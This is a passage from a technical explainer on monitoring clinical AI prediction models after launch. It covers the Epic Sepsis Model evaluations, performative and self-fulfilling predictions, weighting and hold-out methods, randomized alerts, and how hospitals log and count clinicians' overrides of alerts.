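The window therefore grows while the model is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to fix its length in advance. After an alarm, it contains mainly patients from the new period, who are the right ones for correcting the model. The detector found drift accurately in simulations and case studies, but it still needs enough events to detect a change, so a hospital with 50 events a month will wait months for an alarm about a modest one.

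The example hospital could run one CUSUM for all its patients and a second for patients with scores between 8% and 12%, where an error could change who gets an alert.

Hospitals have little field experience to guide these choices. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources that described a specific monitoring method, but only nine reported using it in a clinic. The sources mostly used AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and few gave a reason for their choice.

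### What counts as an event, and when

All these charts rely on the label being correct. Evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how much a model's apparent performance can depend on the label and on which predictions an evaluator includes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, well below Epic's own figures. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalizations. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), about 12% of which involved sepsis.

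Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labeled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians recognize as sepsis and when they recognize them. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US federal agencies. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

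Epic objected to the threshold. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

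The first point is weak, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. The second is fair but incomplete. The 183 patients had sepsis, had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, but there were 6,971 alerts, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of them.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, another Michigan team, tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors began treating it. They used 77,582 hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and evaluated the model several times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

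| Predictions included | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was right about as often as a random pick from all the hospitalizations would have been. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparently early predictions came after someone was already concerned. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*).

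The AUROC of 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If the evaluation counted most of those 86 hours, the patients without sepsis had far more scores, which made a high maximum more likely.

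Epic replied that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and published better results. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that these included 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in overall antibiotic use. These results are compatible with the Michigan result, because a program built around a mediocre model can still help patients, for example by making staff check for sepsis more often. Better outcomes from such a program therefore don't show that the scores were accurate.

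### Evaluations of the later version

Epic had released a second version of its sepsis model by 2022. The company said hospitals using it had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Independent evidence now supports much of that. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own records. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it fell only slightly when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The old verdict no longer applies to hospitals that have upgraded and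 tuned the model, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

The new version also has limits that an AUROC does not show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. At that sensitivity, between 13% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan occurred under those conditions. The evaluation excluded these cases, so the real share caught there was lower than 60%.

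A third team found that this version performed much worse when judged hour by hour than when judged once per hospitalization. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran it silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston. When they used only the highest score from each hospitalization, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked each hour's score against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing the alert for eight hours after it fired, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could block a later correct one.

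Tuttle and colleagues argue that using each patient's highest score makes a model look more accurate than it is. In their study, patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so they had few chances to trigger a false alert. In the 2024 Michigan study, patients without sepsis stayed much longer, and the same method probably made the model look less accurate than it was. The direction of the bias depends on how long patients with and without sepsis stay, which differs between an emergency department and a ward.

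The hourly figure of 0.62 has problems too. It averages the AUROCs for each hour of a stay, weighted by the number of patients still in the hospital. But 72% of the sepsis cases occurred in the first 12 hours, so many later hours had few events from which to calculate an AUROC. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a 12-hour window and locally tuned models, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

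The choice of evaluation method also affected the measured performance of a sepsis model other than Epic's. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, by Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, applied this model to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. The model's AUROC was 0.67 when they assessed every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they used a single prediction six hours before onset. They prefer the hourly method because it matches how staff would use a model that runs continuously.

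Whether an alert counts as correct can depend on the time window. The patient in bed 12 had her alert at 06:00 and went to the ICU at 15:20, more than nine hours later. The alert was correct under the example hospital's 24-hour window but would have been false under an eight-hour one. The hospital's plan already fixes the event and the unit of counting. It should also fix the window and any rules for silencing alerts, and every later chart should follow the same rules as the silent trial. Otherwise a change in method could look like drift or hide it. If a model is meant to give early warning, the hospital should also report performance separately for predictions made before staff had begun to respond.

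Even a fixed label can depend on what staff do. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis is counted as not having had it. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the label that makes it correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the new version did not add much to the effect. But all four had already been using alerts from the old version, which may have raised the earlier rates in the same way.

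## Measuring a model whose use changes the outcomes

An alert can change a patient's outcome as well as the label in the record. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of an event, so 400 of them would have it without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 30%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 200 events occur. The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) is 0.5, and the model appears to predict twice the true risk.

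If the hospital mistakes this for drift, it may recalibrate the model to fit the new outcomes. The model then predicts a 20% risk for the same patients, which is below the threshold, so they are not treated and the 400 events return.

| Period | Predicted risk | Treatment | Events | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 40% | No | 400 | 1.0 |
| After launch | 40% | Yes | 200 | 0.5 |
| After recalibration | 20% | No | 400 | 2.0 |
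| After a second recalibration | 40% | Yes | 200 | 0.5 |

Performativity is the effect that using a model has on the outcomes by which it is later judged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by deployment, and uses D(θ) for the data that follow when a hospital deploys a model with parameters θ. Recalibration changes θ and therefore D(θ), so each correction in the table fits the period before it but is wrong for the next one.

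If doctors treat in proportion to the score instead of using a threshold, the cycle can settle at the wrong level. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score of 30% could lead doctors to give a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score would then be perfectly calibrated even though the patient was undertreated.

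The example hospital's plan has the same weakness. In a typical quarter, the hospital has 3,000 admissions, 360 patients with alerts and 150 deteriorations, 90 of them after an alert. Suppose nurses respond well enough to prevent 36 of those 90. The O:E ratio falls to 0.76 (114/150), positive predictive value falls from 25% to 15% (54/360), and sensitivity falls from 60% to 47% (54/114). All three figures breach the hospital's limits. If the nurses prevented 51 deteriorations, sensitivity would fall to 39%, and the plan would require the hospital to switch the model off.

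Predictions can also cause the outcome they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts a readmission model, which prompts staff to prevent the readmission, with a mortality model, which may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from patients it rates as high risk. When those patients then die, the prediction looks correct.

### A harmful model that keeps its accuracy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a self-fulfilling model can look better after launch. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and it reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors.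 But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws it from the patients who would have benefited.

With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this.

| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

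Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart.

The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before launch, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC after launch is at least as high as before. This always happens if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, because the treatment goes to the group where the outcome was already more common.

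Whether the model is harmful depends on which group gained or lost treatment and how the treatment affects that group. The model's accuracy on past records has no bearing on this, so a model that does very well in validation can still be harmful. In this simple case, however, a change in AUROC shows whether the model caused harm or benefit if we also know the old policy and whether the outcome is good or bad.

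| Predicted outcome | Who gets treatment now | Policy before launch | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | High-risk patients | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad | High-risk patients | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good | Patients with the best outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good | Patients with the best outlook | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The example hospital is closest to the first row, because staff could not respond to alerts before they were introduced. In that case, a fall in AUROC would be a good sign. But a broken laboratory feed would also lower the AUROC, and the table applies only if nothing except the treatment policy has changed.

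In numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Nobody has shown how common the problem is in practice. It could arise in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

A model that was calibrated before launch can remain calibrated afterwards only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment policy has not changed or the treatment does not affect the predicted outcome. In the example of 1,000 patients, the O:E ratio would have stayed at 1 only if doctors had ignored the model or the treatment had not worked.

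Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a model calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. Such a model could lead doctors to stop an ineffective treatment, which would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects. In a real hospital, drift could also raise the O:E ratio while successful treatment lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out. Still, an O:E ratio of 1, which is good news in a silent trial, is ambiguous after launch because it may mean that the alerts achieve nothing.

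### Retraining, and several models at once

Rebuilding a model on records collected after its launch can do more damage than recalibrating it. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes how Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this using 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care.

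In the first scenario, a mortality model that was retrained once lost 9% to 39% of its specificity with sensitivity fixed at 90%, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). Some patients arrived very ill, were treated because of the model and survived. Their records then became training data, so the retrained model underestimates the risk associated with signs of severe illness. To catch 90% of deaths, it has to flag more patients who would have lived.

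Using one model can also worsen another's performance. In the second scenario, the researchers built a mortality model after a kidney-injury model had been in use, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using the first model had changed the second model's training data. In the third scenario, both models ran at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

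These losses depend on how the simulation represented clinicians' responses, so they could be larger or smaller in a real hospital. The practical advice doesn't depend on their exact size. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when and how predictions influence decisions, and simulating a model's updating strategy at each site before using it there (ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023)). The example hospital would need such a record for every model that affects its ward patients, including any that other departments run.

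### What would have happened without treatment

To judge the model in the first example, the hospital needs to know how many of the 1,000 patients would have had the event without treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes how to monitor a model against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either schedules an early follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one.

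Each patient has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is whether the patient would be readmitted with the appointment, and Y(0) is whether they would be readmitted without it. The hospital sees only one of the two. If clinicians give appointments mainly to patients with a high predicted risk, some of those patients avoid readmission as a result, and the measured positive predictive value underestimates how often they would have been readmitted without an appointment.

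The hospital then has to choose what should trigger an alarm. Feng and colleagues compare three criteria:

- Average predictive values. For each treatment option, the positive and negative predictive values must stay above set limits. This is the easiest criterion to interpret, but a fall in one group of patients can disappear in the average.
- Predictive values in subgroups. The same limits apply within groups that the hospital has chosen in advance. This is more sensitive, but the hospital needs more data to set the limits and has to correct for the extra tests.
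- No overconfident risks. In every group, a predicted risk above 50% must not exceed the true risk by more than a tolerance, δ, and a predicted risk below 50% must not fall short of it by more than δ. This is the strictest criterion, but an alarm may concern a tiny group, or an error that was there from the start.

For each criterion, the hospital can use ordinary records (observational data) or assign treatment partly at random (randomized data). With ordinary records, it has to correct for how clinicians chose whom to treat. The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received.

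Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients with a 40% risk are frail, and that doctors treat frail patients more often.

| | Risk if untreated | Share treated | Untreated patients | Events among them | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 frail | 60% | 80% | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| 500 less frail | 20% | 20% | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Total | 40% | 50% | 500 | 140 | | 400 |

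The event rate among untreated patients is 140/500, or 28%, so checking only those patients would make the model appear to overestimate risk. Weighting recovers the correct rate of 400/1,000, or 40%, because each untreated frail patient represents five frail patients.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment option. If doctors treated all the frail patients, there would be no untreated frail patients to weight. Even if they treated 99%, the five untreated patients would each have a weight of 100, and one more event among them would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. A good model makes this problem worse, since clinicians who trust it will treat nearly everyone it flags.

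Exchangeability means that, among patients who look the same in the data, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. If the doctors judged frailty by eye and nobody recorded it, the analyst could only give all untreated patients the same weight, and the estimate would be 28% again. No test on the data can confirm exchangeability.

Randomizing treatment satisfies both assumptions, because the hospital sets the probabilities itself. The probabilities need not be equal. A flagged patient could have an 80% chance of receiving the recommended treatment and a 20% chance of receiving the alternative, as long as the hospital records those figures.

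The overconfidence criterion has fewer requirements than the other two because it compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the treatment the patient actually had. It therefore uses no weights and does not need positivity to control false alarms, though with ordinary records it still needs exchangeability. The other two criteria also require a period after launch, before monitoring can begin, in which the hospital only learns how clinicians choose treatments.

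### A simulated fault after 500 patients

Feng and colleagues tested these options with CUSUM charts in a simulation with one patient at each time point. At time 500, the link between patients' data and readmission changed suddenly. They ran 12 versions, varying whether the change affected outcomes with or without the appointment, whether its size was 10 or 20 percentage points, and whether it applied to all patients, a group that the charts tracked, or a group that they did not.

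The study also tested a naive chart, which ignored how clinicians had chosen treatments. It detected the change fastest when every patient was affected, but was among the slowest in some other versions. Its speed was partly accidental, because clinicians acting on the model's predictions had already lowered its positive predictive value when it went live, which left the chart closer to an alarm before anything went wrong.

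Among the charts that corrected for treatment, the one for overconfident risks was consistently the best at detecting the change. But the simulated fault moved true risks toward 50%, which made the predictions overconfident, so that chart had an advantage. It might do less well at detecting a fault that made the predictions underconfident.

Randomization sped up detection when the fault affected patients with an appointment, who were the smaller group without randomization, but slowed it when the fault affected the other patients. It made little difference for the overconfidence criterion, so Feng and colleagues consider that criterion, used with ordinary records, a reasonable choice for monitoring the readmission model. However, exchangeability held by design in the simulation because the clinicians based their decisions only on the model's predictions, whereas real clinicians also examine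 the patient.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

A simpler approach is to leave out the treated patients and not weight the rest. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the hospital charts calibration instead of an overall measure such as AUROC. The approach also requires either exchangeability or a selection bias that stays constant. In the table above, the event rate among untreated patients is 12 percentage points too low. If that gap stays constant, a hospital can use 28% as its baseline and watch for changes from it.

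The gap may well change as clinicians get used to a model. If doctors began to treat 90% of the frail patients instead of 80%, the rate among untreated patients would fall to 24%, with no change in the model or the patients. Users' likelihood of responding to TREWS, a sepsis warning system, varied with their earlier experience of it. Too much trust also delays detection, because few high-risk patients remain untreated.

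The example hospital can already use a version of this method, because only patients at or above the 10% threshold have alerts. If the O:E ratio falls among patients with alerts and stays near 1 among the others, the nurses' response is a plausible explanation. If it falls in both groups, as it would after the step-down unit opened, something else has changed. About 60 deteriorations a quarter occur without an alert, so chance could put the ratio for patients without alerts anywhere from 0.78 to 1.28. The check can therefore detect only large changes, and it can't show whether the predicted risks above the threshold are still right.

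### Withholding scores from some patients

To learn what happens to patients without the model, a hospital can create a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom it does not use the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose this for updating a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with a high score take aspirin, which lowers their risk, so a new model built on their outcomes would underestimate the danger for similar women. The new model would instead learn only from women in the hold-out set, who would receive the usual care without a score. Data from women who had a score but did not take aspirin would not be enough.

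A small hold-out set gives an inaccurate new model, and a large one leaves more women without the benefit of the score. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that with a hold-out set of well-chosen size, the total harm grows with the number of patients to the power of 2/3. Eight times as many patients would mean only four times the harm. If a hospital keeps using a score that is slightly wrong, the harm grows in proportion to the number of patients. The case for a hold-out set is therefore stronger for a national screening program than for a single hospital.

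If the example hospital withheld scores from 10% of its patients, it would have about 60 deteriorations in the hold-out set after a year, enough to estimate the O:E ratio with an interval of roughly 0.78 to 1.28. Collecting 200 deteriorations for a calibration curve would take more than three years. If alerts prevent 40% of the deteriorations they precede, as in the example above, about 14 patients a year would deteriorate because the hospital had withheld their alerts.

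Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not having a hold-out set can be unethical, because the errors then affect everybody. That argument justifies the practice for patients as a whole, but the burden falls on the people in the hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the practice in terms of benefit, harm, autonomy and justice. It also discusses informed consent, telling patients the truth, and equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which option is better. Equipoise is easiest to defend early on, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. After a year of good results, withholding them would be much harder to justify.

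### Randomizing alerts

The hospital would learn faster by calculating every score and randomly withholding some of the alerts, because patients below the threshold would not have had one anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number of patients needed in each group to detect that predictions affect outcomes:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

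where a and b are the event rates in the two groups, and 3.84 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5% level. If 25% of flagged patients deteriorate without an alert and 15% with one, N is 123. If the hospital randomized all its admissions, the rates would be 5% and 3.8%, and N would be about 2,240.

These are minimum figures. At that size, the expected test result is exactly at the cut-off, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital needs about twice as many patients, which would take four months with flagged patients only and nine months with all admissions. During the four months, about 25 patients would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it.

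Small effects may not be detectable. If alerts reduced the overall rate only from 5% to 4.5%, the formula shows that detecting the change would require about 13,900 patients in each group, or more than two years of admissions. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases "regions of indistinguishability". They also assume that the effect is the same for all patients. If alerts helped surgical patients and harmed medical ones, the average could show no effect.

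One proposal is to assign predictions at random before anyone builds a model. This would be hard to justify in medicine, where a random prediction of death could lead doctors to stop treatment. Withholding a real alert is less drastic, and easiest to defend for patients just above the alert threshold, who are expected to benefit least from one. But a trial limited to those patients would not show whether a higher predicted risk, such as 40%, is accurate.

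### Predicting the risk under each treatment

A model can avoid the problem in the first example by giving two risks, 40% without treatment and 20% with it. The 200 events among treated patients would then match the 20% prediction, so nobody would have a reason to recalibrate. Giving both risks is called prediction under intervention, and it doesn't require withholding scores from any patients.

Prediction under intervention becomes difficult when the same patient returns. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a person with a systolic blood pressure of 140 who starts medication and returns with a pressure of 130. Suppose their original risk of cardiovascular disease was 20%, and the drug reduces it by a fifth, to 16%, entirely by lowering blood pressure. A standard model of this type reduces the risk once for the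 lower pressure and again for the drug, so it gives 12.8% instead of 16%.

Their first solution is to keep using the pressure from before treatment. This becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors, so a second model estimates each treatment's effect through the risk factors it changes. The second model had an integrated calibration index of 0.005 when tested on the records of 4 million people in the UK. A third version, which combines an ordinary prediction at the first visit with a separate model for later changes, reduced the index to 0.001.

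These are very small errors, but calibration against observed outcomes cannot confirm the risk under a treatment that a patient did not have. That prediction depends on causal assumptions, such as that the same drop in blood pressure reduces risk equally, whichever treatment causes it. The method also needs a clearly defined treatment. A blood-pressure drug is one, but a nurse's response to a deterioration alert could be a painkiller, fluids, antibiotics or a call to the doctor. The example hospital would have to record and model each of these, so randomizing alerts is probably more practical there.

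### More blood tests after BEACON's alarms

A hospital can also judge a model by a substitute outcome that occurs before treatment has had time to work, such as a raised lactate result within hours of an alert. The hospital doesn't have to withhold alerts from any patient, but the model can still influence the substitute outcome.

Noori and colleagues found that staff in Bern ordered a lactate test in 74% of the four-hour periods after BEACON's alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Adjusted for the time since the last test, the testing rate was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% interval 1.29 to 2.62).

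This does not show that the alarms caused the extra tests. BEACON raises an alarm when a patient seems to be getting worse, and a doctor at the bedside may notice the same signs and order a test without looking at the alarm. The randomly chosen periods include many in which the patient was stable and nobody had a reason to test. Randomly withholding some alarms would distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing patients just above and just below the alarm threshold, as in the Stanford comparison, would provide weaker evidence but would not require withholding any alarms.

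Whatever the reason for the extra tests, they make raised lactate a biased measure. Suppose lactate is raised in 20% of periods, whether or not they follow an alarm. Testing 74% of patients after an alarm would reveal it in 14.8% of those periods, and testing 60% at other times would reveal it in 12%, so the alarms would seem to predict raised lactate when they did not. Statisticians call this verification bias. It also affects BEACON's main outcome, because a lactate level above 2 millimoles per liter is part of the definition of circulatory failure. Testing every patient on a fixed schedule would remove the bias but would require many unnecessary blood tests.

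## Recording what clinicians do with the output

To separate a model's errors from the effects of its alerts, a hospital has to know what staff did after each alert. A count of overrides is not enough, because it leaves out alerts that nobody saw and does not distinguish a nurse who examined the patient from one who just closed the alert.

### Six things that can happen to an alert

In the example hospital, 120 patients a month have an alert that tells the nurse to examine them and call the ward doctor. Suppose the hospital tracks one alert per patient. The numbers are invented.

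| What happened | Alerts | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Never displayed | 12 | A score of 10% or more, but no display time |
| Displayed but not seen | 18 | A display time, but no opening time |
| Dismissed without review | 30 | Closed within seconds, with no sign of a check on the patient |
| Considered and rejected | 15 | A check on the patient, then "no escalation" |
| Partly followed | 15 | A lesser action, such as asking the doctor to look in on the next round |
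| Accepted | 30 | A call to the doctor |

The hospital needs a log of every score to find alerts that never appeared. Faults stop some alerts from appearing, but hospitals also mute alerts on purpose. In Bern, the BEACON model issues no further alarms for a set period after each one, and Noori and colleagues report that this period lengthens for patients whose risk stays high.

A pop-up that blocks the screen forces a click, so the log records when it was opened. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that a score on a dashboard interrupts less but is also less visible. The log may not show whether anyone looked at the score.

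If the log stores only which button was pressed, a careless rejection looks the same as a careful one. The nurse for bed 12 opened the alert at 06:09, examined the patient and chose "no escalation". A colleague who chose it after two seconds would leave the same entry, unless the log also held the time of the answer and any new observations. A quick answer can still be reasonable. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, or when they were not on the patient's main team. Sometimes the alert is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant for hospital admissions but also fired when outpatient staff opened the chart.

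The nurse's response at bed 12 is a borderline case because she did one of the two things the alert recommended. The hospital has to decide in advance how to classify such responses. Here, the rule is that a response without a call to the doctor is an override, so hers is recorded as one.

Clinicians who accept an alert don't always act on it. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for primary-care doctors whose patients had kidney disease and high blood pressure. Accepting the alert only placed the recommended orders in a basket. Doctors then signed 33% of the orders to start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, and 12% of the orders to raise its dose. Doctors who had the alert still took the recommended action more often than those who did not (49.9% against 34.6%), so some of them probably acted on it later,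 outside the alert window. A log of clicks would have shown neither how many orders went unsigned nor the difference between the two groups.

One remedy, used in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, is to count a response only if a clinical action follows, such as an order or a new diagnosis. This stricter rule misses alerts that inform clinicians without changing care. Hospital doctors in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described helpful alerts as "good to know", though these often did not change treatment.

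### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the nurse clicked "no escalation" in 15 of the 30 quick dismissals and closed the window without answering in the other 15. In that case, nurses saw 90 alerts and answered 75. The override rate for this invented month could be any of the following.

| Counted as overrides | Divided by | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| "No escalation" answers (30) | Alerts fired (120) | 25% |
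| "No escalation" answers (30) | Alerts seen (90) | 33% |
| "No escalation" answers (30) | Alerts answered (75) | 40% |
| The same, plus windows closed without an answer (45) | Alerts seen (90) | 50% |
| The same, plus alerts partly followed (60) | Alerts seen (90) | 67% |

A vendor could quote an override rate of 25% to show that nurses trust its model, and a hospital could quote 67% to show that nurses think for themselves. The most sensible denominator is the number of alerts seen, because nobody can override an alert they have not seen. The hospital should also report the share of alerts seen, here 75%, because unseen alerts don't protect patients. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly recommends tracking exposure, response time and reasons instead of a single override rate.

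The rate also depends on how long the hospital waits for an answer. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the evaluated alerts, or about 34% of all alerts. The two figures are close because clinicians evaluated most alerts. If the hospitals had closed the log after an hour, they would have recorded almost half of the alerts as unanswered.

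What counts as an override also depends on what the system recommends. In the program described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency nurses passed about 55% of sepsis alerts on to doctors. The other 45% were not overrides, because the program let nurses decide which alerts to pass on. In the example hospital, the alert recommends a call, so not making the call would be an override.

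Vendors may receive only part of this information. *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health data standards organization HL7, covers how record systems request and display advice from outside software. Its feedback message allows two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden", and the reason for an override is optional. The record system sends no feedback if the user never interacts with the advice, partly because the user may still act on it later. In the example, the vendor would hear about at most 90 of the 120 alerts. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, a working draft for the next version, keeps the same two outcomes, so the hospital has to log display and opening times itself.

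### Nine fields for one alert

MedLog, the common format for logging medical AI, can hold most of what the hospital needs to record. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (June 28, 2026) describes it as an open protocol with four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. For bed 12, its nine fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry for bed 12 at 06:00 |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, event identifier and protocol version |
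| Model | Name and version, with a link to its documentation |
| User | The hourly scheduled job, and the nurse who received the alert |
| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | Pulse 112, breathing rate 24 and the other inputs, each with its time |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | How much each input added to the score |
| Outputs | A risk of 13%, and the text of the alert |
| Outcomes | Painkiller given; transfer to the ICU at 15:20 |
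| Feedback | "No escalation", with the reason "pain" |

The entry builds up over the day from separate messages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* defines different messages for the start of a run, an internal artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome and user feedback. Messages from the same run can share a run identifier, and each can also refer to the earlier event it adds to. For bed 12, the start message is sent at 06:00, the nurse's answer some time after 06:09, and the transfer after 15:20. Messages can't be changed once written, so the nurse's answer, "pain", stays in the log as typed even after everyone knows about the infection.

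The protocol leaves some gaps for the hospital to fill. It requires the user field to name the process that called the model, but to name the people involved only where possible, so a minimal entry could leave out the nurse. A message that content appeared on a screen does not prove that anyone read it, and the hospital has to decide where to record when someone opened the content.

As with the lactate tests after BEACON's alarms, timing alone is weak evidence that an alert led to an order. A doctor's statement that the alert prompted the order is stronger evidence, so Noori and colleagues suggest recording the strength of each link between an alert and an order.

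### Fifteen patients with tetanus

One of the MedLog pilots, at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, recorded clinicians' responses in some detail. A model estimated tetanus severity from pulse waves, which a wearable sensor measured continuously. Over 289 days, 15 patients generated 3,406 records, and clinicians annotated 1,105 of them (32%) with their view of the patient and the alert.

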